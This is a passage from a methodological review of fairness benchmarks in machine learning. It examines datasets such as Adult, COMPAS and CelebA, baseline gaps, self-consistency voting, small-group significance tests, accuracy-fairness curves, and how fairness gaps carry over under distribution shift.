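Not all of this disagreement comes from data preparation. Replacing age with marital status changes the question, so a different ranking is expected. Error rates in a small group are also so noisy that two rankings could disagree even if the data had not changed. Comparing rankings from two sets of random splits of the same version would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

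### Missing values, features and splits

FairGround can treat missing values by dropping the column, dropping the rows, or filling the gaps. By default, it fills numerical columns with the median and treats missing categorical values as a separate category. Dropping rows can change the population. In Adult, it removes 3,620 people, of whom only about 13% have high incomes, and raises the overall high-income share slightly, from 23.9% to 24.8%. In a dataset where one group has more incomplete rows, dropping them could change the gap between groups. Comparing each group's size and base rate before and after takes a few lines of code.

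Turning categories into 0/1 columns can also produce too many columns for the number of rows. Han and colleagues end up with 101 columns for Adult but 405 for COMPAS, which has only 6,172 rows. Most of the COMPAS columns are presumably descriptions of criminal charges. A column that equals 1 for only three people helps a model memorize those three, and the model's predictions will then depend on whether they were in the training data. FairGround limits each categorical column to 200 values by default and groups the rarer ones together.

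After the split, researchers should use only the training rows to compute the medians or averages that fill in missing values or rescale columns. They should also set the rule for ending training in advance. Han and colleagues found in tabular and image data that fairness gaps fluctuate much more during training than accuracy does, so a researcher who chooses the stopping point after looking at test results can choose one where the gap is small by chance.

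Han and colleagues collected published accuracies from five papers and found a spread of 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. They attribute the spread to inconsistent preparation and splits, but the comparison can't show this because the papers proposed different fairness methods, which lower accuracy by different amounts. The lowest figure on Adult, about 0.68, is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. Training one plain baseline on each paper's version of the data would isolate the total effect of preparation.

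Each repeated run should use a new seed for both the data split and any randomness in training. FairGround's experiments use five seeds, and Han and colleagues use ten.

### The plain baseline on 15 tasks

Han and colleagues ran their plain baseline ten times on each dataset to see whether there was a disparity to reduce. The table gives their averages and standard deviations in percentage points. Values for two sensitive attributes are in the same order as the attributes. The number in parentheses is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, based on their label ratios. "Accepted" includes datasets that they accept with a warning about large variation. The census tasks cover California only.

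| Task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender; race | 85% (75%) | 16.7 ± 0.7; 12.2 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9; 8.8 ± 2.9 | 14.2 ± 3.1; 13.1 ± 2.7 | Accepted |
| COMPAS | Gender; race | 67% (55%) | 13.4 ± 2.5; 16.8 ± 3.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7; 20.1 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 6.0; 29.0 ± 6.7 | Accepted |
| German Credit | Gender; age | 75% (70%) | 7.4 ± 4.4; 12.2 ± 6.0 | 2.7 ± 1.8; 8.3 ± 6.1 | 14.5 ± 11.6; 18.0 ± 10.7 | Rejected |
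| Bank Marketing | Age | 91% (89%) | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | Rejected |
| KDD Census | Gender; race | 95% (94%) | 3.6 ± 1.6; 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.8 ± 0.4; 0.3 ± 0.3 | 15.0 ± 7.1; 6.6 ± 5.8 | Rejected |
| ACSIncome | Gender; race | 82% (59%) | 9.1 ± 0.3; 9.8 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 0.4; 6.2 ± 0.5 | 3.4 ± 0.6; 9.7 ± 0.7 | Accepted |
| ACSEmployment | Gender; race | 82% (54%) | 0.6 ± 0.2; 1.4 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.2; 2.2 ± 0.5 | 10.8 ± 0.2; 3.5 ± 0.8 | Rejected |
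| ACSPublicCoverage | Gender; race | 72% (63%) | 2.1 ± 0.6; 0.5 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 1.0; 4.0 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 1.3; 4.6 ± 0.4 | Rejected |
| ACSMobility | Gender; race | 77% (77%) | 0.2 ± 0.2; 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1; 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.5; 0.8 ± 1.1 | Rejected |
| ACSTravelTime | Gender; race | 66% (52%) | 8.6 ± 0.5; 9.6 ± 0.7 | 5.7 ± 0.4; 6.5 ± 1.0 | 12.9 ± 0.8; 15.2 ± 1.2 | Accepted |
| CelebA, attractive | Gender; age | 78% (51%) | 52.4 ± 1.3; 41.9 ± 1.0 | 35.5 ± 1.8; 18.8 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 3.2; 37.4 ± 2.3 | Accepted |
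| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender; age | 83% (68%) | 33.9 ± 1.4; 10.3 ± 0.7 | 39.6 ± 3.5; 6.5 ± 1.9 | 52.7 ± 4.3; 10.6 ± 2.2 | Accepted |
| CelebA, smiling | Gender; age | 90% (52%) | 14.1 ± 1.1; 5.9 ± 0.8 | 6.5 ± 1.1; 0.8 ± 0.8 | 7.0 ± 1.2; 6.5 ± 1.1 | Accepted |
| UTKFace | Gender; race | 83% (53%) | 25.7 ± 1.9; 23.3 ± 1.7 | 17.2 ± 2.6; 16.7 ± 2.7 | 28.7 ± 4.1; 23.1 ± 3.6 | Accepted |
| Jigsaw comments | Gender | 68% | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 4.9 ± 3.9 | 13.4 ± 6.5 | Accepted |

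Some of the rejections are clearly right. The baseline is hardly better than a constant prediction on ACSMobility, and noise could account for much of the gap on German Credit.

The rejection of ACSEmployment is wrong for anyone who cares about error rates. Its demographic parity gap by gender is 0.60 points, but its equalized odds gap is 10.77, more than 50 times its standard deviation. The true positive rates differ by only 0.9 points, so the false positive rates must differ by about 10. A small example shows how a model can have one gap without the other:

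| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50 | 40 |
| Employed and predicted employed | 45 | 36 |
| Not employed | 50 | 60 |
| Not employed but predicted employed | 9 | 18 |
| Total predicted employed | 54 | 54 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 30% |

A larger share of the men have jobs, but the model wrongly predicts that a larger share of the unemployed women have them, so it predicts employment at the same rate for both groups. An agency that used these predictions to find unemployed people would miss 30% of the unemployed women and 18% of the unemployed men. There is therefore no disparity for a demographic parity method to reduce, but an equalized odds method has a gap of 12 percentage points to close.

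KDD Census has a similar problem, made worse by its label coding. Because 1 means low income, the equal opportunity gap of 0.8 points by gender measures only low earners, whom the model nearly always classifies correctly. The equalized odds gap of 15.0 points implies that among high earners, the model's error rates for men and women differ by at least 14 points. If 1 meant high income, as in Adult, this difference would be the equal opportunity gap. It varies a lot between runs but is not negligible.

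Other verdicts also depend on the criterion. ACSPublicCoverage is rejected for race with an equal opportunity gap of 4.0 points, whereas ACSIncome is accepted for gender with a gap of 1.8. Variation is also treated inconsistently. Bank Marketing is rejected with a demographic parity gap 2.5 times its standard deviation, while the Jigsaw comments are accepted for race with a gap of 4.6 ± 2.3, twice its standard deviation.

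Han and colleagues say that the verdicts are their own recommendation and that the right measure depends on the application. Their numbers are more useful, because a researcher can look up the gap that a method is meant to reduce for a given attribute and ignore the verdicts in the last column.

### Does the gap survive averaging over many models?

Even a large gap could be due to chance in one training run, and Cooper and colleagues argue that this is common. They set aside a test set, drew 101 random samples with replacement from the training data, trained a model on each sample, and repeated the procedure for ten splits.

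For each person in the test set, they calculated the probability that two of the models agree, which they call self-consistency. If B₀ of B models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

This score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction was effectively random, because it depended on which sample the model was trained on.

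Their remedy is to let the 101 models vote and to make no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75, so roughly 85% of the models have to agree. A second version abstains less often by first combining models into groups and then letting the groups vote. On COMPAS with logistic regression, they report false positive rate gaps of 2.1 points for the average single model, 3.0 for the first version and 1.8 for the second. They conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that papers with larger gaps relied on too few models. The exceptions are Adult and ACSEmployment by sex.

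This argument is partly convincing. Across 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, the false positive rate ranged from 10 percentage points higher for non-white defendants to 4 points higher for white defendants. If a paper trains only one model, the difference it reports could be anywhere in that range.

The small averages don't use the usual false positive rate. Among non-white defendants, the reported false positive rate of 14.7% and false negative rate of 18.3% add up to 33.0%, the reported total error rate. With the usual definitions, the total error rate is a weighted average of the two rates, so it must lie between them. The reported rates must therefore be shares of the whole group, even though the paper defines them in the usual way.

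The usual rates can be recovered. The model predicted rearrest for 45.3% of non-white defendants. Subtracting the 14.7% who were false positives leaves 30.6% true positives, and adding the 18.3% false negatives gives a base rate of 48.9%. The other 51.1% were not rearrested, so the false positive rate is 14.7/51.1, or 29%. The same steps give 21% for white defendants. For all three versions, the gaps in percentage points are:

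| | Average single model | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate gap, as printed | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| False positive rate gap, usual definition | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| False negative rate gap, as printed | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| False negative rate gap, usual definition | 16 | 21 | 18 |

So the disparity on COMPAS remains after averaging, and voting makes the gap in false negatives somewhat larger. The single-model figures are also close to Han and colleagues' baseline, in which true positive rates differ by 20 points between racial groups. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* gives the same 2 to 3 points for COMPAS and needs the same correction.

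On Adult, the unusual definition reverses the direction of the gap. The printed false negative rates are 5.5% for women and 12.2% for men, which makes the model look worse for men. But far fewer women than men have high incomes. Among high earners, the model misses 48% of the women and 38% of the men.

There are other reasons for caution about Cooper and colleagues' results. They compare white with non-white defendants, which shrinks the gap in the COMPAS ratings from 21 points to 14. Their rates after voting leave out everyone on whom the models disagreed, although somebody still has to decide those cases. This excludes about 23% of people with logistic regression and over 60% with decision trees in the first version. On German Credit they report statistical equivalence between men and women, but a test set with 30% of their rows would have about 28 women, too few to establish that.

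An average over models also describes a training procedure, while a court or bank would normally use one model. If that model has a gap of 10 points, that gap affects people even if other training samples would have produced a smaller one. The advice to train many models and report the whole range of gaps is still good, and following it takes little compute on small tables.

### Testing small groups

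Training many models doesn't address the other source of noise, the limited number of people in the test set. This is most serious for intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, such as young Hispanic women. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that adapts to group size. The test is also in Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

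The test compares the share of a group that a trained model predicts positive with the share among everyone else. It needs four counts, the positive and negative predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four are at least 30, the method uses a standard large-sample test. It divides the gap by its standard error and reports a disparity if a result that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

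If any count is below 30, the method uses a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts from a flat prior, which amounts to adding 1 to each count, then draws many plausible pairs of values for the two shares given the data and computes the gap between each pair. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the method reports a disparity.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Suppose that a model predicts the bad outcome for 90% of the population and for all n members of a group. With the flat prior, the lower end of the 95% interval for the group's rate is

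0.025^(1/(n + 1))

This exceeds 0.9 only if n is at least 35. A group of 34 could therefore receive only bad predictions without the test finding a disparity. When the bad outcome is rarer, the test can find a disparity in smaller groups. If the overall share is 30%, it finds one in a group of ten when at least six predictions are bad, and if the share is 50%, when at least nine are. The thesis uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of group sizes in which no result could be significant.

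Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with the common rule that a gap above 10 points is unfair, using 20 random splits each of COMPAS and Adult. For one small group on COMPAS, about half of the splits were unfair under the rule, but the test showed no significant disparity in any of them. The test also detected a gap for a large group on Adult that was below 10 points and so did not count as unfair under the rule.

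ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file has 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants, so a test set with a third of the rows would have about 11 and 6. Instead of dropping or merging these groups, a paper can report their rates with intervals and state that the data can't settle whether a disparity exists. This is more informative than leaving them out, but the paper must not present the absence of a significant result as evidence of equal treatment.

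Race, age and sex as coded for COMPAS produce 83 groups, counting single attributes and all combinations. The method tests each group at the 5% level, so even a model with no disparities could produce up to about four false alarms on average. Researchers should use a stricter level or choose the groups of interest beforehand.

The main results also concern demographic parity. The same approach works for equal opportunity, but it uses only people with Y = 1, so more groups become too small. The test treats the model as fixed, so a significant gap may disappear when the researcher retrains the model on another sample. A claim about a training method therefore also requires repeated training.

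## Comparing methods on several datasets

Most fairness methods have a setting that determines how much accuracy they give up for a smaller gap between groups. If method A reaches 83% accuracy with an 8-point gap and method B reaches 80% with a 3-point gap, either could be better, because a stronger setting might reduce A's gap to 3 points while keeping its accuracy above 80%. A fair comparison therefore requires training each method at many settings.

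### Accuracy-fairness curves

For penalty methods, the setting is λ, the weight on the disparity term. A researcher trains several models at each value of λ and plots their average accuracy against their average gap. The curve starts at λ = 0, the baseline with no penalty. One method beats another if it is more accurate at every gap. The curves often cross, and then the choice depends on how large a gap is acceptable.

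The values of λ should cover the range from the baseline to a gap near zero for each method, which can require a lot of training. Han and colleagues tried 14 values for each gap penalty and 15 for HSIC. *ABCFair* (2024), which benchmarks 10 methods on six tables, also has to test many strengths to fill in its results and leaves a more efficient search to later work.

The plot should include a constant prediction, which has no gap, and the plain baseline at other thresholds. Han and colleagues' baseline selects about 25% of men and 8% of women on Adult. If a higher threshold halved both rates, the gap would fall from 17 points to about 8 without any fairness method. A penalty that also pushes scores below 0.5 can be credited with the same reduction.

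In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) vary the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and find that the gaps of a logistic regression on Adult fluctuate considerably. Their test of learned fair representations (LFR), which re-encodes the data before training, also shows why the constant prediction belongs on the plot. On German Credit, LFR gave all 1,000 people the label "good", which produced a perfect demographic parity score but made the dataset useless.

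Some papers reduce a curve to a single number, such as the hypervolume. This is the area of the plot, up to a fixed worst point, that contains every point that at least one of the method's models matches or beats on both axes. Bad models don't lower it as long as the method also produces good ones. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an inverted hypervolume, which grows when some settings give poor results. A method with high values on both can work well, but only with the right setting.

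### What normalising hides

To show many datasets in one plot, Han and colleagues divide each method's accuracy and gap by those of the plain baseline. The baseline is then at (1, 1) on every dataset, and a method that halves the gap has a relative gap of 0.5. This works badly when the baseline gap is close to zero, as it is on ACSMobility. The following example uses Han and colleagues' baseline gaps and two invented methods.

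| | Adult, by sex | ACSMobility, by race | Average normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 16.67 points | 0.11 points | 1.00 |
| Method A | 4.17 points (0.25) | 0.33 points (3.00) | 1.63 |
| Method B | 15.00 points (0.90) | 0.05 points (0.45) | 0.68 |

Method A removes three quarters of a large disparity on one dataset and adds about 0.2 points to a negligible disparity on the other, yet its average is worse than the baseline's. Method B has the best average even though it barely changes the disparity on either dataset.

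The denominator is also uncertain. The baseline gap on ACSMobility has a standard deviation of 0.17 points over ten runs, so its average has a standard error of about 0.05 points. The true baseline gap could plausibly be 0.2 points or almost zero, so method A's normalised gap could be 1.5 or many times that.

A different problem with normalised accuracy is that it can make a classifier that predicts the same label for everyone look nearly ideal. On KDD Census, always predicting the more common label gives a normalised accuracy of 0.99 and a gap of zero, but on UTKFace it gives a normalised accuracy of only 0.64.

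It is safer to plot each dataset separately and report changes in percentage points. If a paper does average normalised gaps, it should leave out scenarios where the baseline gap is not clearly larger than its variation between runs.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark's results in 2023

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 GPU hours. They compared gap penalties, the Prejudice Remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing and LAFTR. LAFTR trains an encoder whose output should be enough to reconstruct the input and predict Y, but not to predict S.

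HSIC gave the best trade-off overall and was especially good on tables. On images, both its accuracy and its fairness were worse. Han and colleagues don't explain the drop, but batch size may have contributed. HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of examples within a batch, and they used batches of 128 images, compared with 1,024 to 4,096 rows for most of the tables. Repeating the image runs with larger batches would test this.

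For most methods, a larger λ gave a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered over the plot instead of forming a curve, so a user could not choose a point on the trade-off by setting λ. LAFTR also uses an adversary, but its gaps were the most stable of any method during training.

The ranking is based on demographic parity, which Han and colleagues measured with the demographic parity gap and the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. HSIC had an advantage because it penalises dependence between score and group, which both measures detect. A ranking by equal opportunity could look different, since the HSIC penalty that Shkabrii and colleagues tested on Adult widened the equal opportunity gap.

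The results on text are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues converted each comment to a vector with the language model BERT and trained a small network on the vectors. Changing λ affected the ratio of the two selection rates but not the demographic parity gap. This can happen if both rates change by the same amount. If they rise from 40% and 48% to 60% and 68%, the gap stays at 8 points but the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.88. An improvement in the ratio alone may therefore mean only that the model flags more comments.

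Han and colleagues also report that the fairness gaps fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tables and images, and that the reverse was true on text. However, they describe both accuracy and fairness as unstable in the sentence reporting the reversal, and their caption under the training curves describes the same pattern as on tables and images. The reversal is too uncertain to rely on without rerunning the experiment.

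### Later work with better-tuned baselines

The 2023 benchmark trained all methods with the same optimizer and starting learning rate. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) object in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* that fixed settings can favor one method over another and that the benchmark mostly covers older methods. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They compared 13 methods on seven image datasets, including CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace.

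For the baseline, they chose from many plain models the one whose accuracies in the two groups came closest to the best accuracy any model had reached in each. A fairness method had to match or beat the baseline's accuracy in both groups. If several of its models did, they chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap between the groups.

Most methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. A gap penalty never improved accuracy for both groups on the test data, and it lowered accuracy for both on five of the seven datasets. Retraining only the last layer of the network met the standard on the validation data for all seven datasets, but on the test data for only two. Tan and colleagues used the validation data to choose models. Choosing λ on the test data would hide this kind of failure.

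The standard is about accuracy in each group, which a gap penalty is not designed to equalise. On CelebA, with "wavy hair" as the label and gender as S, the gap penalty cut the demographic parity gap from about 33 points to 24 and the equalized odds gap from 18 to 6, while losing only 1 point of accuracy. (Tan and colleagues report scores where higher is better, and the gaps here are calculated by treating each score as 100 minus the gap.) Someone who wants equal error rates might well accept that trade, so "no better than the baseline" is too harsh a summary of this method.

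Tan and colleagues recommend data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, as a simple way to improve both accuracy and fairness. It raised accuracy in the worse-off group on six of the seven datasets, but the accuracy gap between groups grew slightly on five of them, including CelebA and UTKFace.

Changing the pretrained model can matter more than applying a fairness method. Without training on the task, Google's Gemma 3 classified gender correctly in 97.3% of UTKFace images, compared with 92.8% for the tuned baseline. Its accuracy gap between white people and others was 0.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the baseline. The images come from the internet, so they may have been in Gemma 3's training data. On "wavy hair", its accuracy was only 74%, compared with 86.6% for the baseline.

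*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares fairness methods on tabular data. Conventional methods consistently did better than those that try to make a language model fairer through the prompt and the examples in it.

### Who gains and who loses when a gap closes

A curve shows the size of a gap but not how the method reduced it. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on five tables with four types of model, and recorded each group's rates before and after applying each method. They coded the favorable outcome as 1 in every table, so in COMPAS a positive prediction means no recidivism.

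The privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of 256 combinations of method and task with a single sensitive attribute, and rose in 7%. The other group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The relative size of these changes varied by method. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points and raised the other group's by only 0.6. Adjusting predictions after training to equalise odds lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.4 points and raised the other group's by 4.4.

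Chen and colleagues contrast this zero-sum pattern with earlier findings on images and text, where fairness methods made results worse for every group. The two findings may not conflict, because selection rates and accuracy are different measures. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B qualify for a loan, and a perfect classifier selects exactly those people. A fairness method then equalises the selection rates at 35% by rejecting 15 qualified people in A and accepting 15 unqualified people in B. Group B gains 15 loans and group A loses 15, but accuracy falls from 100% to 85% in both groups. A paper should report both selection rates and error rates for each group, because a method can raise a group's selection rate while making its predictions less accurate.

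### FairGround: 136 scenarios

The comparisons above cover at most 14 datasets each. *Bias Begins with Data* introduces the FairGround library and uses it to run seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on 136 scenarios from 44 tables, with five seeds each, for a total of 5,440 models. Four of the seven methods work during training, including adversarial debiasing and the method by Agarwal and colleagues that Ding and colleagues used on census data. Two edit the data, and one sets a separate threshold for each group.

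For tables with up to three sensitive attributes, the scenarios include each attribute and each pair. For tables with more, they include only single attributes. The 44 tables are not all independent. Ten come from the American Community Survey, and German Credit and Bank Marketing each appear in four versions. Counting each source once leaves 22, three of which are simulated.

No method was consistently best. LFR, adversarial debiasing and Agarwal and colleagues' method often ranked well, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios. LFR sometimes failed to run, in some cases because all labels had become the same, and adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy in narrowing the gap. Two papers that each test on three or four tables could therefore rank different methods first because they used different tables.

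Many of the interventions changed a score by at most 0.01 (1 percentage point). *Bias Begins with Data* describes these as cases where popular methods are ineffective, but that conclusion is too strong for methods with an adjustable strength. The 5,440 runs equal eight models times 136 scenarios times five seeds, so each method had only one configuration per scenario. A stronger penalty might have changed the same scores much more. A full comparison would need results for each method across a range of strengths.

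The paper's "equalized odds difference" uses only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap and would not reflect a reduced difference in false positive rates. The baseline is also always a logistic regression, while adversarial debiasing trains a neural network, so some of the difference between their results may come from the change of model.

FairGround then trained random forests to predict how well each method would do from properties of the dataset. How well a model can predict S from the other features mattered for every method. The difference in base rates was important for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less on the predictability of S and more on the share of columns that held integers or yes/no values.

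There is a simple reason to expect the predictability of S to matter. If a classifier does not receive S, its prediction Ŷ is a function of the other features, so one can use Ŷ as a guess about S. The balanced accuracy of this guess is

(1 + demographic parity gap)/2

A classifier's output can be treated as a guess of the sensitive attribute S, and no guess based on the same features can beat the best possible predictor of S. If that predictor has a balanced accuracy of b, the demographic parity gap can be at most 2b − 1. With b = 0.55, no classifier on those features can have a gap above 10 percentage points, so a fairness method has little gap to reduce. With b = 0.95, the limit is 90 points. The same argument applies to the equal opportunity gap if b is computed only on people with Y = 1.

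Researchers can check this with little compute before a large experiment by training a model to predict S. The result is only an estimate of b, because a better model might predict S more accurately. The estimate can be high even if the baseline has no gap, since the features that predict S may be unrelated to Y.

### One post-processing method in eight evaluations

A baseline gap near zero causes problems in practice as well as in normalised plots. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a threshold for each group after training. The results don't show how in-processing methods, such as a penalty or an adversary, would behave, but the errors Narla found in the measurements could occur in a test of any method.

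The eight evaluations cover COMPAS, census income, law school bar exam results (used twice), consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care and school grades, with two or three models for each. When the baseline had a demographic parity gap above 20 points, the method reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When the baseline gap was below 5 points, the method increased it in 3 of 4. If the law school data are counted only once, the 9 of 14 becomes 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is dropped.

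Two checks explain the five large gaps that the method failed to reduce. Four were on COMPAS and the census data, where Narla had measured the gap as the largest difference between any two racial groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could determine the result. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the method reduced the gap in 13 of 14 cases. Excluding these groups alone lowered the equalized odds gap of one COMPAS baseline from 100 points to 30.

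The last failure was with a random forest on the school grades. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the forest's training rows, which the forest had memorised. The gap on new students rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on rows left out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

The gap grew in 3 of the 4 near-fair cases, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The four cases come from two loan datasets, and the increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. A gap of half a point can hardly shrink, so nearly any change of thresholds will increase it.

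These baselines were also nearly fair mainly because they predicted default for very few borrowers. On the consumer loans, one model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, although 20% defaulted. Its gap was only 2.4 points, but it predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. ThresholdOptimizer brought that ratio close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group. Some of that increase was unrelated to fairness, because ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy while the baseline used the standard threshold. As Narla acknowledges, a baseline with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy would separate this effect from that of the fairness constraint.

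Narla advises checking the baseline gap first. Anyone who does this should also check the selection rates, because two very low rates can have a small gap but a large ratio.

### The same gap on tables, faces and text

Table, image and text datasets differ too much for a gap of 10 points to mean the same amount of unfairness in each, but benchmarks that combine them treat it as if it did.

| | Tables: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit | Faces: UTKFace, CelebA | Text: CivilComments |
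|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigned S | The respondents (Adult), officials (COMPAS) or a bank (German Credit) | An annotator, partly with a program's help (UTKFace), or a labeling company (CelebA) | Crowd workers, who marked the identities a comment mentions |
| What Y records | Income, rearrest or repayment on time | An estimated age, or an impression such as "attractive" | Whether at least half of the raters called the comment toxic |
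| What a positive prediction does to a person | Nothing (Adult), may keep a defendant in jail (COMPAS), or gets an applicant a loan (German Credit) | Usually nothing; in an age check, it lets the person in | Removes the writer's comment, whatever the writer's own identity |
| Whether a model reads S from the input | Only if the researcher keeps the column, though other columns may reveal it | Yes, from the same picture that the annotator or company judged | Yes, because the mention of the identity is part of the comment |

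An equal opportunity gap of 10 points means something different on German Credit, CelebA and CivilComments, so an average of the three gaps doesn't measure harm to anyone. On German Credit, the model would refuse 10 more of every 100 reliable borrowers in one group than in the other. On CelebA, with "attractive" as the label, the gap is only a difference in how often the model agrees with the labeling company. On CivilComments, 10 more of every 100 toxic comments about one group stay online than about the other, which benefits the people who wrote them and leaves the people they attack worse off.

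The property in the last row of the table affects how hard the task is for a fairness method. In tabular data, a researcher can delete S and the columns that reveal it most clearly. In a photograph, apparent gender is nearly always visible, so b is close to 1 and the limit of 2b − 1 allows a gap of almost 100 points. An in-processing method then has to keep the network from using information that is easy to extract from the image. In comments, disregarding the identity mentioned can also reduce accuracy, for example when a comment insults a religion.

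A comparison across all three kinds of data can still show whether an algorithm reduces the quantity it penalises. Papers that make this comparison should rank methods separately for tables, faces and text. HSIC's lead in 2023 came largely from its results on tables. Neither FairGround's experiment nor Tan and colleagues' benchmark included HSIC, so it is not yet known whether it would keep that lead against newer methods and better-tuned baselines.

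## Choosing datasets for a claim and testing whether the result carries over

A paper that reports a smaller gap between groups on Adult or COMPAS may be claiming that its algorithm works as designed, that it beats other algorithms, that it would reduce a disparity in lending or the courts, or that people would be better off if somebody used it. Papers often offer one experiment as evidence for all four claims, although each needs different data.

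### Four claims and the data they need

| Claim | Data it needs | Standard datasets that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm meets its stated constraint | Groups, labels and a baseline gap clearly larger than the noise | Many, including ACSIncome, CelebA and COMPAS; a simulation also works |
| It beats another algorithm in general | Many scenarios from independent sources, with both algorithms tuned on each | None alone; a collection such as FairGround's comes closest, for tables |
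| It would reduce a disparity in a given domain | The people, groups and outcomes that the model would meet in use | Only in part: COMPAS for recorded rearrest, Credit Card Default for people who already have a card |
| It would leave people better off | What happened to people after decisions made with and without the algorithm | None |

A claim that an algorithm satisfies a constraint is the easiest to support. If the claim is that the algorithm keeps the demographic parity gap below 5 points, even a dataset with bad labels can be used to test it, because demographic parity doesn't use the label. The test set only has to be large enough to distinguish a gap of 5 points from one of, say, 8.

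The sample size for a claim that one algorithm beats another in general is the number of scenarios tested, not the number of people in the data. Another million rows of census data would make the result on that table more precise but wouldn't add a new scenario.

A claim about a domain depends on how closely the dataset's rows resemble the cases the model would decide. A claim about people's welfare also depends on what the decisions do to them. Suppose a lender approves 100 more applicants from one group and 40 of them default. The demographic parity gap shrinks, but those 40 may end up with debts and a worse credit record. The people who receive the predictions may also ignore them, as judges sometimes do. A dataset of past outcomes can't measure any of this, but the lender could run a trial in which some branches use the new model and others keep the old one.

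### What must stay the same

A gap measured in one place can change in another because the two places may differ in their mix of people, in the relation between features and label within a group, in how labels and groups are recorded, or in the decision that follows the prediction.

In the example below, a lender approves everyone who has a permanent job and refuses everyone else. Each column describes 100 people. Group A is the same in all three towns, and group B is identical to it in Town 1.

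| | Group A, and group B in Town 1 | Group B in Town 2 | Group B in Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, would repay | 56 | 28 | 49 |
| Permanent job, would default | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| No permanent job, would repay | 24 | 42 | 21 |
| No permanent job, would default | 16 | 28 | 24 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Base rate (would repay) | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 40% | 70% |
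| False positive rate | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Demographic parity gap with group A | 0 points | 30 points | 5 points |
| Equal opportunity gap with group A | 0 points | 30 points | 0 points |

In Town 2, half as many people in group B have permanent jobs as in Town 1. People with a permanent job are still 93% likely to repay, and people without one are still 60% likely. The relation between the feature and the label is the same, and so is the classifier, but both gaps go from zero to 30 points.

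Group B has the same base rate in Town 3 as in Town 2, but for a different reason. As in Town 1, 70% of the people who would repay have permanent jobs, but fewer people would repay. The error rates stay the same, so equalized odds still holds, and the demographic parity gap is only 5 points.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general conditions. For a fixed classifier, the demographic parity gap carries over if each group's features have the same distribution in both settings. The equalized odds gap carries over if the features have the same distribution in both settings among people with the same group and label. Town 2 meets neither condition, and Town 3 meets only the one for equalized odds.

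In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that equalized odds still holds after the kind of change that occurs in Town 3, but demographic parity generally does not. A group's approval rate shifts by the change in its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates, which is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points here.

The kind of change to expect depends on the task. A disease causes symptoms, so if more people in one group fall ill, those who are ill may have much the same symptoms as before, as in Town 3. Education and occupation affect income, so a group that is less educated in another state resembles Town 2. Equalized odds is therefore not a safe choice for every task where the model may be used in a new place.

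Changing only the relative sizes of the groups does not affect a fixed classifier's gaps. If it approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 40 points whether the second group makes up a tenth of the population or half. The overall approval rate does change, falling from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from 0 to 100%. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the size of this drop always equals the demographic parity gap.

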